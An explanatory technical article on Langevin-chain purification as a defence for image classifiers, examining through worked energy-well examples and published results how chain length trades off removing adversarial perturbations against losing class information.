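# Chain length, mixing and loss of class information in Langevin purification

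## Adversarial images, energy models and the Langevin chain

Langevin purification is a defence for image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "ship" or "frog". An attacker can make a classifier name the wrong category by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Purification tries to undo the change before classification by passing every incoming picture through a generative model, a model of what natural images look like. In the Langevin version, the model alters the picture in a chain of tiny, partly random steps. The number of steps, K, is the chain length.

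Early attempts used about ten steps and added little protection. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021) ran chains of 1,500 steps, and their defence was competitive with the standard alternative of the time, at least against the attacks they ran. Most purification methods now rely on diffusion models, a newer family of image generators, according to *NAPPure* (2025). The Langevin chain is still the simplest setting for studying how much processing removes an attack and how much also removes the content of the picture.

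### The classifier and the attacked image

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, which makes a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to run from 0 to 1. The classifier takes the list and returns ten numbers called logits, one per category, and its prediction is the category with the largest logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any fixed value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities without changing their order.

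*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an image that is close to an original by some measure of distance but that the classifier gets wrong. The difference between the two images is the adversarial perturbation. For CIFAR-10, the usual measure is the largest change to any one of the 3,072 numbers in an image (the ℓ∞ distance), and the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. Ordinary image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so each value can move by up to eight levels, roughly 3% of the range. The attacker may change every value at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) use the same limit, written as 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

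Without a defense, the classifier that Hill and colleagues set out to protect correctly labels 95.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but none after a standard attack within the 8/255 limit.

Natural accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Both figures are needed because the defender can't know which images are perturbed and so purifies all of them, including the clean ones. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) also use the term original accuracy for the classifier's accuracy on clean images without the defence. The drop from original to natural accuracy is the loss caused by the defence. In the 2021 experiments it was about eleven points, from 95.3%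 to 84.1%.

Hill and colleagues also count an image as a robust failure if the defended classifier misclassifies its clean version. Under that rule, robust accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, and a purifier that blurs the difference between a cat and a dog lowers both.

### An energy for every image

The generative model in this defence is an energy-based model. It consists of a neural network U that takes an image x and returns a single number, the energy of that image. The energy defines a probability density over all possible images:

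p(x) = exp(-U(x)) / Z

Images with lower energy are more probable. An energy difference of 1 makes the lower-energy image about 2.7 times as probable, and a difference of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable. Z is the sum of exp(-U(x)) over every possible image, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for images of this size, but purification doesn't need it. Purification uses only the direction in which probability rises, and Z doesn't affect that direction because it is the same for every image.

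Training uses images without labels. At each update, the researchers take a batch of real photographs and a batch of images sampled from the current model, then adjust the network's weights to lower the energy of the photographs and raise the energy of the samples. If the model gives too much probability to some kind of unrealistic picture, that kind appears among the samples and its energy rises. The adjustments cancel out on average once the network no longer separates samples from photographs. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes this scheme in detail and shows how much depends on the sampling method. The samples come from Langevin chains, which are also used later for purification. In 2021, Hill and colleagues used 100 steps per update and started most chains from images left over from earlier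 updates. Training with such short chains does not ensure that much longer chains will produce realistic images, and Nijkamp and colleagues found that long chains from earlier models drifted to oversaturated pictures.

The energy network is trained on unlabeled images, so it does not explicitly represent classes such as "frog" or "truck". It can preserve the class of a frog image only to the extent that frog images occupy their own low-energy region, surrounded by higher energy.

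A trained energy model is also a poor detector of attacks. Hill and colleagues compared the energies of natural images, attacked images and uniform random noise. The noise had energies tens of thousands of units above the other two groups, but images attacked with a perturbation of 8/255 had only marginally higher energy than natural ones.

### One Langevin step

A Langevin step turns the current image X_k into the next one:

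X_{k+1} = X_k - (τ²/2)∇U(X_k) + τZ_k

The gradient ∇U(X_k) is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image, and each number gives the rate at which the energy would rise if that value increased. Subtracting the gradient moves the image towards lower energy, and so towards images that the model considers more probable. Z_k (unrelated to the constant Z above) is a new list of 3,072 independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The step size τ scales the gradient by τ²/2 and the noise by τ. With this scaling, the chain samples from p(x) in the long run, but only if τ is very small or a correction is added that accepts or rejects each step. Nijkamp and colleagues note that most researchers leave the correction out.

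Hill and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so each step adds random noise of about 0.01 to every value in the image (on a scale from 0 to 1), or two and a half brightness levels, and multiplies the gradient by only 0.00005. Without the gradient, the noise would produce a typical displacement of 0.01 × √K after K steps. That is 0.032 after ten steps, about the size of the attacker's limit, and 0.39 after 1,500 steps, enough to hide the picture under static. The gradient prevents this because, although it is weak in any single step, it pulls in a consistent direction wherever the noise has made the image improbable, while the random pushes partly cancel one another.

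*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) uses α for the step size, where α = τ², so its α of 0.0001 corresponds to a τ of 0.01.

Each step depends only on the current image and fresh noise, so the starting image has less and less influence as the chain runs. In the limit of infinitely many steps it has none, and the chain reaches its steady state, the distribution p(x). Researchers call this loss of influence mixing, or say that the chain "forgets" its start.

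### Purifying one image

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a frog so that the classifier's largest logit is the one for "truck". The defender sets X_0 equal to the altered photograph, whereas people who use an energy-based model to generate pictures often start the chain from random noise. The defender then runs K Langevin steps and passes the result, X_K, to the classifier, which computes its ten logits as usual. If purification succeeds, X_K is a slightly different picture of a frog, without the pattern that produced "truck".

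Each Langevin step adds random noise, so two chains started from the same photograph end in different images and occasionally get different labels. Hill and colleagues therefore average the logits over many chains, 150 in their main evaluation, before choosing the class.

The method is appealing because the classifier needs no retraining. Adversarial training, the standard defence, shows a classifier attacked images throughout its training, and each new classifier requires the same heavy computation again. Hill and colleagues trained their energy model on unlabelled images and, separately, their classifier in the ordinary way, using no attacked images for either. One purifier could therefore in principle protect several classifiers that work on the same kind of image. Hill and colleagues contrast this with earlier defences that transform the input so heavily that their designers had to retrain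 the classifier on transformed images, which they consider a form of adversarial training.

The drawback is that the computation moves from training to inference. Each image needs K evaluations of the energy gradient per chain before it can be classified. Yoon and colleagues thought that running more than 1,000 steps took too much computation to be practical, and they designed a purifier that needs far fewer.

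Apart from compute, two requirements constrain K. The chain must run long enough for the perturbation to stop influencing the result, but must end while the result still depends on what the photograph showed. The steady-state property guarantees that a long enough chain erases any perturbation, but Hill and colleagues point out that complete mixing would undermine classification, because the chain would move from one category to another. A workable K therefore exists only if the chain loses the perturbation's influence faster than it loses the class information. This is possible because a chain tends to explore the region around its start quickly and leave it very rarely. These regions are called metastable, and the defence works where their borders roughly match the classifier's borders between categories.

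The terms for chain lengths have changed. *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes short-run chains of about 20 to 200 steps, which are good for generating images; mid-run chains of about 1,000 to 3,000 steps, which are good for defence; and long-run chains of 50,000 steps or more, which test whether the model's steady state is realistic. The 2021 paper calls any chain of about 1,000 steps or more "long-run", so its 1,500-step chains are mid-run in the 2022 terms.

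### Two kinds of attack

Robust accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In the weaker kind of attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier but ignores the purifier, and uses the classifier's gradients to find a perturbation, within the limit, that makes the classifier misclassify the image. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbation over many small steps and keeps it inside the limit throughout. Yoon and colleagues call such attacks "preprocessor-blind" and rank them as the weakest they tried. These attacks test whether the chain removes a perturbation that was not designed to survive it. Against PGD on the bare classifier at 8/255, the 1,500-step defence of 2021 had a robust accuracy of 78.9%.

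An adaptive attacker knows about the purifier and attacks the purifier and classifier together. This is difficult for two reasons. The purifier is random, so a perturbation that beats one chain may fail against the next. The attacker also needs a gradient through every Langevin step, which takes a great deal of memory when there are 1,500 of them. BPDA+EOT, the attack used for most of the results on chain length, addresses both problems. With EOT (expectation over transformation), the attacker averages over several random chains to find a perturbation that works on average. With BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), the attacker runs the real purifier to get the classifier's output, but treats the purifier as the identity when computing the gradient. The justification is that a good purifier returns an image close to its input.

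Athalye and colleagues devised BPDA to test defences that seemed strong only because their gradients were hard to use. Of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, they found that seven had this weakness, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. Hill and colleagues therefore used BPDA+EOT as their main test. Under this attack at 8/255, their defence's robust accuracy was 54.9%, compared with the 78.9% above.

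Even that figure now looks far too high. Du and colleagues, including Hill, found a way to compute the exact gradient through all 1,500 steps with a fixed amount of memory. They retrained the energy model with a smoother activation function so that exact gradients would be well behaved, and tested it on 510 CIFAR-10 images at the same 8/255 limit. The model's robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA+EOT, close to the original result, but only 6.1% under the exact-gradient attack.

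Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it, and here the bound turned out to be very loose. The identity approximates a purifier that runs ten steps fairly well, but one that runs thousands much less well. When robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT rises with K, some of the rise may therefore come from a weaker attack, and those figures alone don't show how much. Natural accuracy involves no attacker, so a fall in it as K grows is clear evidence that the chain is losing class information.

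## A two-well example of forgetting the perturbation before the class

Two energy functions, simple enough to solve by hand, show how a perturbation can fade faster than the class. One has a single minimum. The other has two, each representing a class, with a ridge of higher energy between them. Their shapes are arbitrary and keep the arithmetic short. They don't come from an image model, so the step counts illustrate a mechanism and don't predict how a trained model behaves. The step size is τ = 0.01 throughout, as in the 2021 defence.

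### One well

Take a single pixel value x, measured from the value that the model considers most probable, and give it the energy

U(x) = x² / (2s²)

Plotted against x, this is a bowl-shaped curve, or well. A chain that runs in it for a long time spreads out in a bell curve with a standard deviation of almost exactly s, so s is the width of the well. The gradient is x/s², and the Langevin step becomes

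X_{k+1} = (1 - τ²/(2s²)) X_k + τZ_k

One chain now starts at the clean value and another at the attacked value. The noise averages to zero, so the gap between the chains' average positions shrinks by the factor 1 - τ²/(2s²) at every step. After about 2s²/τ² steps, the gap falls to 1/e, or 37%, of its original size. That takes 18 steps in a well of width 0.03, 200 steps at width 0.1 and 1,800 steps at width 0.3. The gap takes a hundred times as long to shrink by this amount in a well ten times as wide, because the wider well has flatter sides that pull the value back more weakly.

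An image has 3,072 such values. Suppose they are independent, each sits in a well of width 0.1, and the attacker shifts each one by the full 8/255. After 100 steps, the average shift per value has fallen from 0.031 to 0.019, while the noise has spread each value by about 0.08. The shift is undetectable from one value alone, but a classifier uses all 3,072 at once, and the small shifts add up.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For a sample from one of them, it is the average logarithm of how much more probable that sample is under its own distribution than under the other, and it is zero when the two are identical. For two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread it equals D²/(2v), where D is the straight-line distance between their centres and v is the variance of each value. For the chains from the clean and the attacked image,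 it falls as follows:

| Steps K | KL divergence | Largest possible difference in label shares (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,430 | 100 |
| 100 | 87 | 100 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 5 |
| 1,500 | 0.00004 | 0.4 |

For any classifier applied to the end of a chain, the share of chains labeled "truck" can differ between the clean and the attacked image by at most the number of percentage points in the last column. At 100 steps, an ideal classifier could still tell which image a chain started from with practically no errors. At 1,000 steps, the attack can overturn a majority vote over many chains only if the two leading classes were already within about ten points of each other on the clean image.

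This covers every attack inside the 8/255 limit, including those not yet invented, because moving all 3,072 values by the full amount is the largest displacement the limit allows. A measured robust accuracy gives no such guarantee. However, the guarantee assumes that all of image space is one well.

### Why a chain can't add information about the class

The same well also erases everything else about the picture, and no later step can bring it back. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The received photograph carries some information about its class. Each Langevin step then uses only the current image and fresh noise. For any process of this kind, the data-processing inequality holds:

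I(class; X_K) ≤ I(class; X_{K-1}) ≤ ... ≤ I(class; X_0)

So a chain of any length, under any fixed energy function, cannot produce an image more informative about its class than the photograph the defender received.

Purification can still raise accuracy because neural classifiers use class information imperfectly. An attacked image of a frog still looks like a frog to a person, so the information is present even though the classifier gets the class wrong. The chain helps by discarding details that cause such errors. A small, similar effect may occur even without an attack. In tests by Hill and colleagues, ten Langevin steps raised accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 95.9%, although the images held no more class information afterwards.

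How fast the information drains away depends on the energy. Liang, Mitra and Wibisono (2024), in *On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, proved a limit for single wells, using the same uncorrected Langevin step. In the notation of this example, the information that X_K holds about X_0 is at most

(1/s²) × r^{2K} / (1 - r^{2K}) × Var(X_0), where r = 1 - τ²/(2s²)

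Var(X_0) is the variance of the starting images, summed over all 3,072 values. The well can have any shape that curves at least as sharply as the parabola everywhere, as long as its curvature has an upper limit and the step is small enough for that limit.

If the starting images are scattered as widely as the well, the bound at 1,000 steps is 0.14 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 2.3 nats. A model with a single well of this width would therefore remove both the perturbation and nearly all of the class information within 1,000 steps.

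### Two wells

Let one coordinate x carry the class, with the energy

U(x) = h((x/a)² - 1)²

The energy is zero at the two bottoms, x = a and x = -a, and rises to h on the ridge between them. With h = 5 and a² = 0.4, the bottoms are about 1.26 apart, and the ridge is about 150 times less probable than either bottom. Near each bottom, the energy has the same curvature as the single well of width 0.1, so a small displacement there still shrinks by a factor of e about every 200 steps.

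To change class, a chain must climb the ridge against the gradient, which takes an unusual run of noise in one direction. Kramers' law estimates how long that takes. It grew out of the study of chemical reaction rates, and Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its derivations. Berglund writes it for a process in continuous time. With his potential V set to U/2, his noise level ε set to 1/2 and 1/τ² steps to each unit of time, it becomes

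mean crossing time ≈ (4π/τ²) × e^h / √(U''(a) × |U''(0)|) steps

U'' is the curvature of the energy, which is 100 at the bottoms and -50 on the ridge. The formula gives about 264,000 steps.

Berglund explains that waiting times to cross a high barrier are nearly exponentially distributed. A chain that has stayed in its well for 100,000 steps is therefore no more likely to leave in the next thousand than one that has just started. Chains can also cross back, so the share in their first well after K steps is (1 + e^{-2K/T})/2, where T is the mean crossing time. This share is about 99% at 1,500 steps and about 73% at 100,000. When two classes are equally common, the class label carries one bit of information. A single chain retains 0.95 of that bit at 1,500 steps and 0.16 at 100,000.

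A chain of 1,500 steps lasts 7.5 forgetting times within a well but less than 1% of a crossing time. Any chain of about 1,000 to several thousand steps removes a displacement inside the well and nearly always keeps the class.

That window depends heavily on the ridge height, which appears in the exponent of the formula. In the table, h decreases and the bottoms move closer together so that the wells keep their width of 0.1. Berglund also gives an exact integral for the mean time to reach the other bottom in one dimension, which can be used to check the formula. The last column uses the exact times.

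| Ridge height h | Kramers' formula (steps) | Exact integral (steps) | Chains in their first well after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 264,000 | 292,000 | 99% |
| 3 | 36,000 | 43,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 13,000 | 16,000 | 92% |

With h = 2, about a third of the chains are in the wrong well by 10,000 steps. A defender would have to stop soon after the perturbation had faded, and even then some images would end up in the wrong class.

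The formula becomes less accurate as the ridge gets lower, because its derivation assumes noise that is weak compared with the barrier. The crossing time it gives is about a tenth too low at h = 5 and a fifth too low at h = 2. At h = 1 the ridge is more than a third as probable as the bottoms, so a crossing is hardly a distinct event that can be timed.

In a real image space, unlike in the one-coordinate example, the crossing time also depends on how sharply the energy curves in all the other directions. Berglund's version for many dimensions compares these curvatures at the lowest pass over the ridge with those at the bottom of the well. A narrow pass is harder to find than a broad one. If each of the other 3,071 curvatures were 1% higher at the pass than at the bottom, the crossing would take about four million times as long. If each were 1% lower, it would be about five million times faster.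 The energy difference between two images and the pass that separates them is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a chain needs to get across.

### Metastability and the argument for the defence

Each well in the example is a metastable region. Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018), in *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces*, applied this idea to learned models of images. They divided image space into regions so that a chain mixes quickly within each region and very slowly between them. Each region contains an enormous number of low points, separated by ridges low enough for ordinary noise to carry a chain across.

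In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Hill and colleagues base their case for purification on the difference between these two timescales. They call the chain's eventual loss of its starting image memoryless behaviour. Memoryless behaviour would erase the class too, so they rely on intermediate times, when the chain mixes only inside its region. This partial mixing weakens the perturbation and leaves features of the class in place. People who use such chains for sampling usually consider slow mixing a serious defect, but here it protects the class.

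The argument depends on the metastable regions matching the classifier's class boundaries. If one region spans "cat" and "dog", a chain can move from one label to the other without crossing a ridge. Hill and colleagues state that a convergent model and an ordinarily trained classifier align without any adjustment to either. They support this indirectly, by showing that the classifier remains accurate on images from long chains. They add a second argument from chaos theory, based on the balance between the noise and the gradient.

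Theory supports the claim that mixing between regions is slow in high dimensions. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *On the Mode-Seeking Properties of Langevin Dynamics*, studied distributions made of several narrow clusters and one broad, thin component that fills the space between them. They proved that a chain starting in the broad component will almost certainly not come near any narrow cluster unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension. In their simulations on moderately high-dimensional mixtures, chains had not found all the clusters after a million steps.

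The theorem does not cover purification directly. It assumes the exact gradient of the true distribution and a chain that starts between the clusters, whereas a purifier has only a trained network and starts from something close to a photograph. Cheng and colleagues do remark that a chain starting inside a narrow cluster either stays there or escapes and must then search the whole space. The defender wants the chain to stay, because an image that leaves its class region might not enter any class region for a very long time, and the classifier would have to label whatever the chain had reached.

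### Whether the regions match the classes

Maps of learned energies give some direct evidence on alignment. Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018) trained an energy model on the handwritten digits 0 to 3, using about 500 examples of each, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They then tested whether a chain starting at one low-energy image could reach another with a weak pull towards it. If it couldn't, they assigned the two images to different regions.

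The digits 0 and 3 each had one region. The digit 1 had two, one for each direction of slant, and the digit 2 had three. Two other stable regions did not represent digits. Most images within a region showed the same digit, though higher-energy images were often badly formed.

Splitting a class into several regions does not harm purification, since a chain that stays in any of them keeps its label. Low passes between classes do matter, and the map had some. The region of the left-slanting 1 joined that of the 3 at a fairly low energy, and the right-slanting 1 joined a version of the 2. The 0 stayed separate up to a higher energy. So even among four digits, the height of the pass around a class depended on the class and on how the digit was written. Two of the passes were quite shallow, yet the regions on either side remained separate in the travel test, which is consistent with height alone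 not determining the crossing time.

That experiment used a different sampling method because models trained with Langevin chains at the time had landscapes too defective to map. Later work removed some of the doubt. *Divergence Triangle for Joint Training of Generator Model, Energy-based Model, and Inference* (2018) mapped the energy for all ten digits and ten kinds of clothing. The low-energy images within one region mostly belonged to one class, though nobody can locate every low point. Nijkamp and colleagues mapped a convergent energy model and found metastable regions that correspond to recognisable concepts.

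All of this makes alignment plausible, but it doesn't establish the condition that the defence needs. A recognisable concept may not be one of the classifier's categories, and a region that is pure by its true labels may still straddle a boundary that the classifier has put in the wrong place. Finer distinctions may also cause trouble. Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu mapped photographs of ivy at several scales. Close-up images, in which a person can pick out individual leaf shapes, formed many separate regions, while images at a scale where the ivy becomes a uniform texture formed broad regions with little internal structure. They conjecture that a region's stability depends on how easily people can distinguish its images from others. If so, classes that differ mainly in fine texture would have low ridges between them, and a chain would mix them up sooner.

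Chains can be stable even when the learned energy is wrong, as Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023) showed with a one-dimensional example in *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models*. They trained an energy model on 750 points near -2 and 250 near 2, continuing its chains from one update to the next, much as the 2021 defence does. Long chains that started from real data stayed where they were and reproduced the three-to-one split. But the learned energy made the region around -2, which held three quarters of the data, much less probable than the region around 2, and in other training runs the order could reverse. No chain crossed between the two wells during training, so training did not correct their relative depth.

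Purification needs only that each well be deep enough to hold its images for the length of the chain, so it can tolerate some of this error, but not all of it. Suppose that training raised the bottom of one well in the two-well example by 2 units and left the ridge alone. Chains starting in that well would have only 3 units to climb, and the crossing time would fall from 264,000 steps to roughly 36,000. Images would then cross out of that well much faster than they crossed back, so a long enough chain would favour the other class regardless of what the original images showed.

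### Perturbations that outlast the chain

Even with perfect alignment, the two timescales do not guarantee a defence. The chain erases displacement in directions where the energy is steep and preserves it where the energy is flat, whatever the displacement represents. The assumption that the perturbation fades faster than the class may therefore fail.

Any feature that survives 1,500 steps must lie in slow directions, and an attacker can use the same directions. In a well of width 0.3, 43% of a shift remains after 1,500 steps. If all 3,072 values sat in wells that wide, the KL divergence between the clean and the attacked chains would still be 3.9, and a classifier's label shares could differ by up to 84 points. The divergence depends only on the length of the perturbation and the width of the wells along it, so an attacker who keeps the whole perturbation within a few wide directions does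 as much damage as if every direction were wide.

An attacker can also push an image towards the ridge. At the top of the ridge the gradient points outwards on both sides, so a small displacement grows by a factor of e every 400 steps. Berglund's formula for the chance of reaching one point before another gives a clean image at x = 0.2, on the right-hand slope but fairly near the top, a 90% chance of reaching the right-hand bottom before the left-hand one. Moving the image to x = -0.2 cuts that chance to 10%, and a vote over many chains would then nearly always pick the wrong class. Extra steps don't help, because a chain that has settled in the left-hand well will typically stay there for hundreds of thousands of steps.

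The size of the attack that requires depends on how much each pixel value contributes to the coordinate x. If all 3,072 values contribute equally, a shift of 0.4 along x needs a change of only 0.0072 in each value, which is less than two of the eight brightness levels that the limit allows. Changing every value by the full eight levels can move the image 1.74 along x. Since the bottoms of the wells are 1.26 apart, an attacker could move an image from the bottom of one well past the bottom of the other, and purification would return a typical member of the wrong class.

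The distance between the wells in this example is arbitrary. People don't see a frog turn into a truck when every pixel value changes by eight levels, so an accurate model of natural images should keep those classes much further apart. A trained energy model may not do so, and the evidence for one such model is discouraging. The exact-gradient attack by Du and colleagues broke most of the images that had withstood BPDA+EOT. For each image it broke, a perturbation within the 8/255 limit had an effect that lasted through the entire chain. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether those perturbations lay in slow directions or pushed the images over a ridge.

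## Models that lose the class however long the chain runs

In the two-well example, a chain loses its class by crossing an energy barrier into the other well. Trained energy models often fail in a simpler way, because their energy keeps falling as an image moves away from realistic photographs towards pictures with extreme colours. A chain that starts at a photograph of a frog moves to lower energy until the classifier no longer labels it a frog, without having to come near the region of another class.

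### A slope where there should be a well

Suppose that the energy falls by 10 for each unit increase in one pixel's value, with no minimum in the range. At τ = 0.01, the gradient then raises the value by 0.0005 at every step, while the noise moves it randomly up or down.

| Steps K | Drift caused by the slope | Spread caused by the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
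| 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps K, while the spread grows only with the square root of K. After ten steps the slope has moved the value by about one brightness level, which is hard to see under the noise. After 1,500 steps it has moved the value by three quarters of the range from darkest to brightest. A model can therefore look harmless in a ten-step test and still ruin every picture in a long chain.

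A constant slope doesn't remove the attack either. Unlike a well, it pushes the clean and attacked chains equally, so the gap between them stays at 8/255 and only the noise obscures it. If all 3,072 values were on such slopes, the KL divergence between the two chains would still be about 10 after 1,500 steps, compared with 0.00004 in wells of width 0.1.

A saturated picture may still hold some information about its class, since images of frogs and trucks could drift to different saturated pictures. But an ordinary classifier was not trained on such pictures. Retraining it on purified images might recover some labels, but would give up the defence's main attraction, which is that the classifier needs no retraining.

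### Why training tends to produce such models

Nijkamp and colleagues found that the saturated pictures from long chains have far lower energy than real photographs, and that every earlier energy model they examined had this defect. It may have gone unnoticed because the short chains used in training had given realistic images. The researchers call training convergent if, after an initial period, the samples it uses come close to the model's steady state, and non-convergent otherwise. They found that training tends to become non-convergent unless someone tunes the sampler carefully.

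They explain this by noting that training raises the energy only of images that the sampler produces. Suppose each training chain starts from random noise and runs for 100 steps with little added noise. Training then adjusts the strength of the gradient until 100 steps cover the distance from noise to something like a photograph. Training with 200 steps instead weakens the gradient, and the chains still stop at about the same place. Since no sample moves further downhill, no update raises the energy of the images beyond that point.

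Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, describe the result as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" and argue that it is useful anyway. They keep the short chain as an image generator and discard the energy function. This works for generation because the chain always starts from noise and stops at the same step. A purifier starts from an image that already looks like a photograph, and its extra steps lead into parts of the energy landscape that training never corrected.

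Most researchers continue their chains from one training update to the next so that they run for more steps, but often they also restart some of them. In training JEM, a model described below, each update ran 20 Langevin steps and restarted a chain from noise with probability 5%. A chain therefore lasted 20 updates on average, or 400 steps, and only about 2% of chains reached 1,500 steps.

Hill and colleagues never restarted their training chains, but that alone did not give them a convergent model. They also had to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. For the first 50,000 image batches they used Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Adam quickly gave realistic short-run samples, but the long-run samples were still very unrealistic at that point. For the remaining 100,000 batches they used plain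 stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.00005. The short-run samples hardly changed, while the long-run samples gradually came to resemble them.

The reason Adam prevents convergence is not settled. Nijkamp and colleagues report only that it appears to interfere, and that SGD also fails if its learning rate is too high. Crum, Sunny and colleagues point to a likely reason in *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI* (2025). Continued chains always lag behind a model that keeps changing, and they lag further when the weights move faster. A low learning rate gives the samples time to settle into the current landscape, so the updates correct the model in the regions long chains reach.

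### Two older defences at 1,500 steps

Two groups had tried purification with energy models before 2021, both with ten steps at most. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained a model that assigns an image a separate energy for each of ten classes. To classify an image, they ran ten steps from it under each class's energy and chose the class with the lowest final energy. They noticed that long chains produced more saturated images. When they started chains from ordinary test photographs, the object in the picture changed in about 10% of cases. Most images barely moved, which they took as a sign that the photographs sat at peaks of probability. The slope example suggests another explanation, because an image on a gentle slope also barely moves in a short time.

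Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, made a single network do both jobs. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) takes an ordinary classifier's logits and defines the energy of an image as

U(x) = -log(sum over classes of exp(logit))

An image that gets a large logit for any class therefore has low energy. They tested 0, 1 and 10 purification steps. Robust accuracy rose with the number of steps, and they expected it to keep rising, but they did not have the compute to attack a longer chain.

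JEM's training sampler also gives the gradient an unusually large role. It adds noise of 0.01 per step, like the 2021 defence, but multiplies the gradient by 1 instead of 0.00005, so it samples as if the energy were 20,000 times as large as U. An energy difference of 0.001 barely changes the relative probability of two images under the model's own formula, but under this sampler it makes the lower-energy image hundreds of millions of times as probable. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the two numbers separately biases the sampler, and say that it speeds up training. The large gradient multiplier also means that very slight slopes in U can move a chain a long way.

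Hill and colleagues ran the longer test. Each entry below gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy. The attack is PGD at 8/255 on each defence's own bare classifier.

| Energy model | No purification | K = 10 | K = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent model, Hill and colleagues | 95.3% / 0% | 95.9% / 0.01% | 84.1% / 78.9% |
| Du and Mordatch | 47.1% / 32.2% | 48.9% / 36.7% | 48.7% / 37.5%* |
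| JEM, Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.8% / 9.3% | 90.9% / 12.6% | 75.5% / 23.8%* |

*Both figures measured on 1,000 images.

The starred figures have a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points. The change in Du and Mordatch's robust accuracy, from 36.7% to 37.5%, is well within that error. JEM's rise from 12.6% to 23.8% is too large to be sampling error, so Grathwohl and colleagues were right about the direction, at least for an attack this weak. But gaining those eleven points meant losing fifteen points of natural accuracy.

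Robust accuracy divided by natural accuracy roughly measures how much of the attack each chain removed. At 1,500 steps the ratio is 94% for the convergent model, 77% for Du and Mordatch's and 32% for JEM. JEM's chain lost the class of many clean images and left most of the attack in place. The main weakness of Du and Mordatch's defence was its classifier, which was right less than half the time to begin with.

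The table alone isn't enough to prove that the steady state is the cause. The three rows also differ in classifier and network size, and JEM, unlike the convergent model, was trained on labels. Hill and colleagues showed that long-run samples from both older models are oversaturated, and they hypothesize that those defences fail because the models don't converge. They also think convergent training might fix these defences, since neither design rules it out.

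The attack in the table ignores the purifier. Hill and colleagues nevertheless found it as strong as, or much stronger than, the attacks in the original evaluations, which they describe as differentiating through the Langevin steps. Du and Mordatch likewise reported that PGD worked less well when it included the sampling. An attacker who takes the purifier into account should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so these results suggest that the gradients through the chain were too unreliable to use. The robustness that the two groups first reported was probably too high for that reason.

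Researchers still use joint models of this type. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) presents Langevin updates under such a model as a natural way to refine an image. This refinement helps a classifier only if the model's low-energy regions contain realistic images.

### Changing only the optimiser

In a better test of the cause, Hill and colleagues trained a second energy model with the same network and procedure as their convergent one, except that they used Adam throughout. They placed it in front of the same kind of classifier and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images at chain lengths up to 1,000 steps, using a reduced BPDA+EOT attack at 8/255 that averaged over seven chains.

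The Adam-only model did not reach high natural accuracy with long chains, and its robust accuracy was poor at every length. Its images became oversaturated within a few hundred steps. The convergent model still had useful natural accuracy at 1,500 steps and beyond in the sweep Hill and colleagues used to choose their chain length. Robust accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, so a chain can't give a good defence at lengths where natural accuracy has collapsed.

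This is the strongest evidence that convergence matters, because the failure appears without any attack. But it compares one trained model with another, and doesn't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

Hill and colleagues also tracked how realistic the images remained. They started chains from training photographs, ran them for up to 10,000 steps and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) along the way. FID compares the averages and spreads of the features a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images. It is zero when these match and grows as the sets become less alike. FID stayed reasonably low throughout for the convergent model but rose quickly for the non-convergent model as the saturated images appeared.

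A low FID is necessary but not sufficient, because FID describes a whole set of pictures and doesn't track which picture came from which. If the chains turned every frog into a truck and every truck into a frog, FID would stay low. In the two-well example with h = 5, about 27% of chains are in the wrong well after 100,000 steps, yet the overall distribution across the two wells is the same as at the start. FID can therefore detect drift into unrealistic pictures but not the crossings that eventually limit a convergent model, while natural accuracy detects both.

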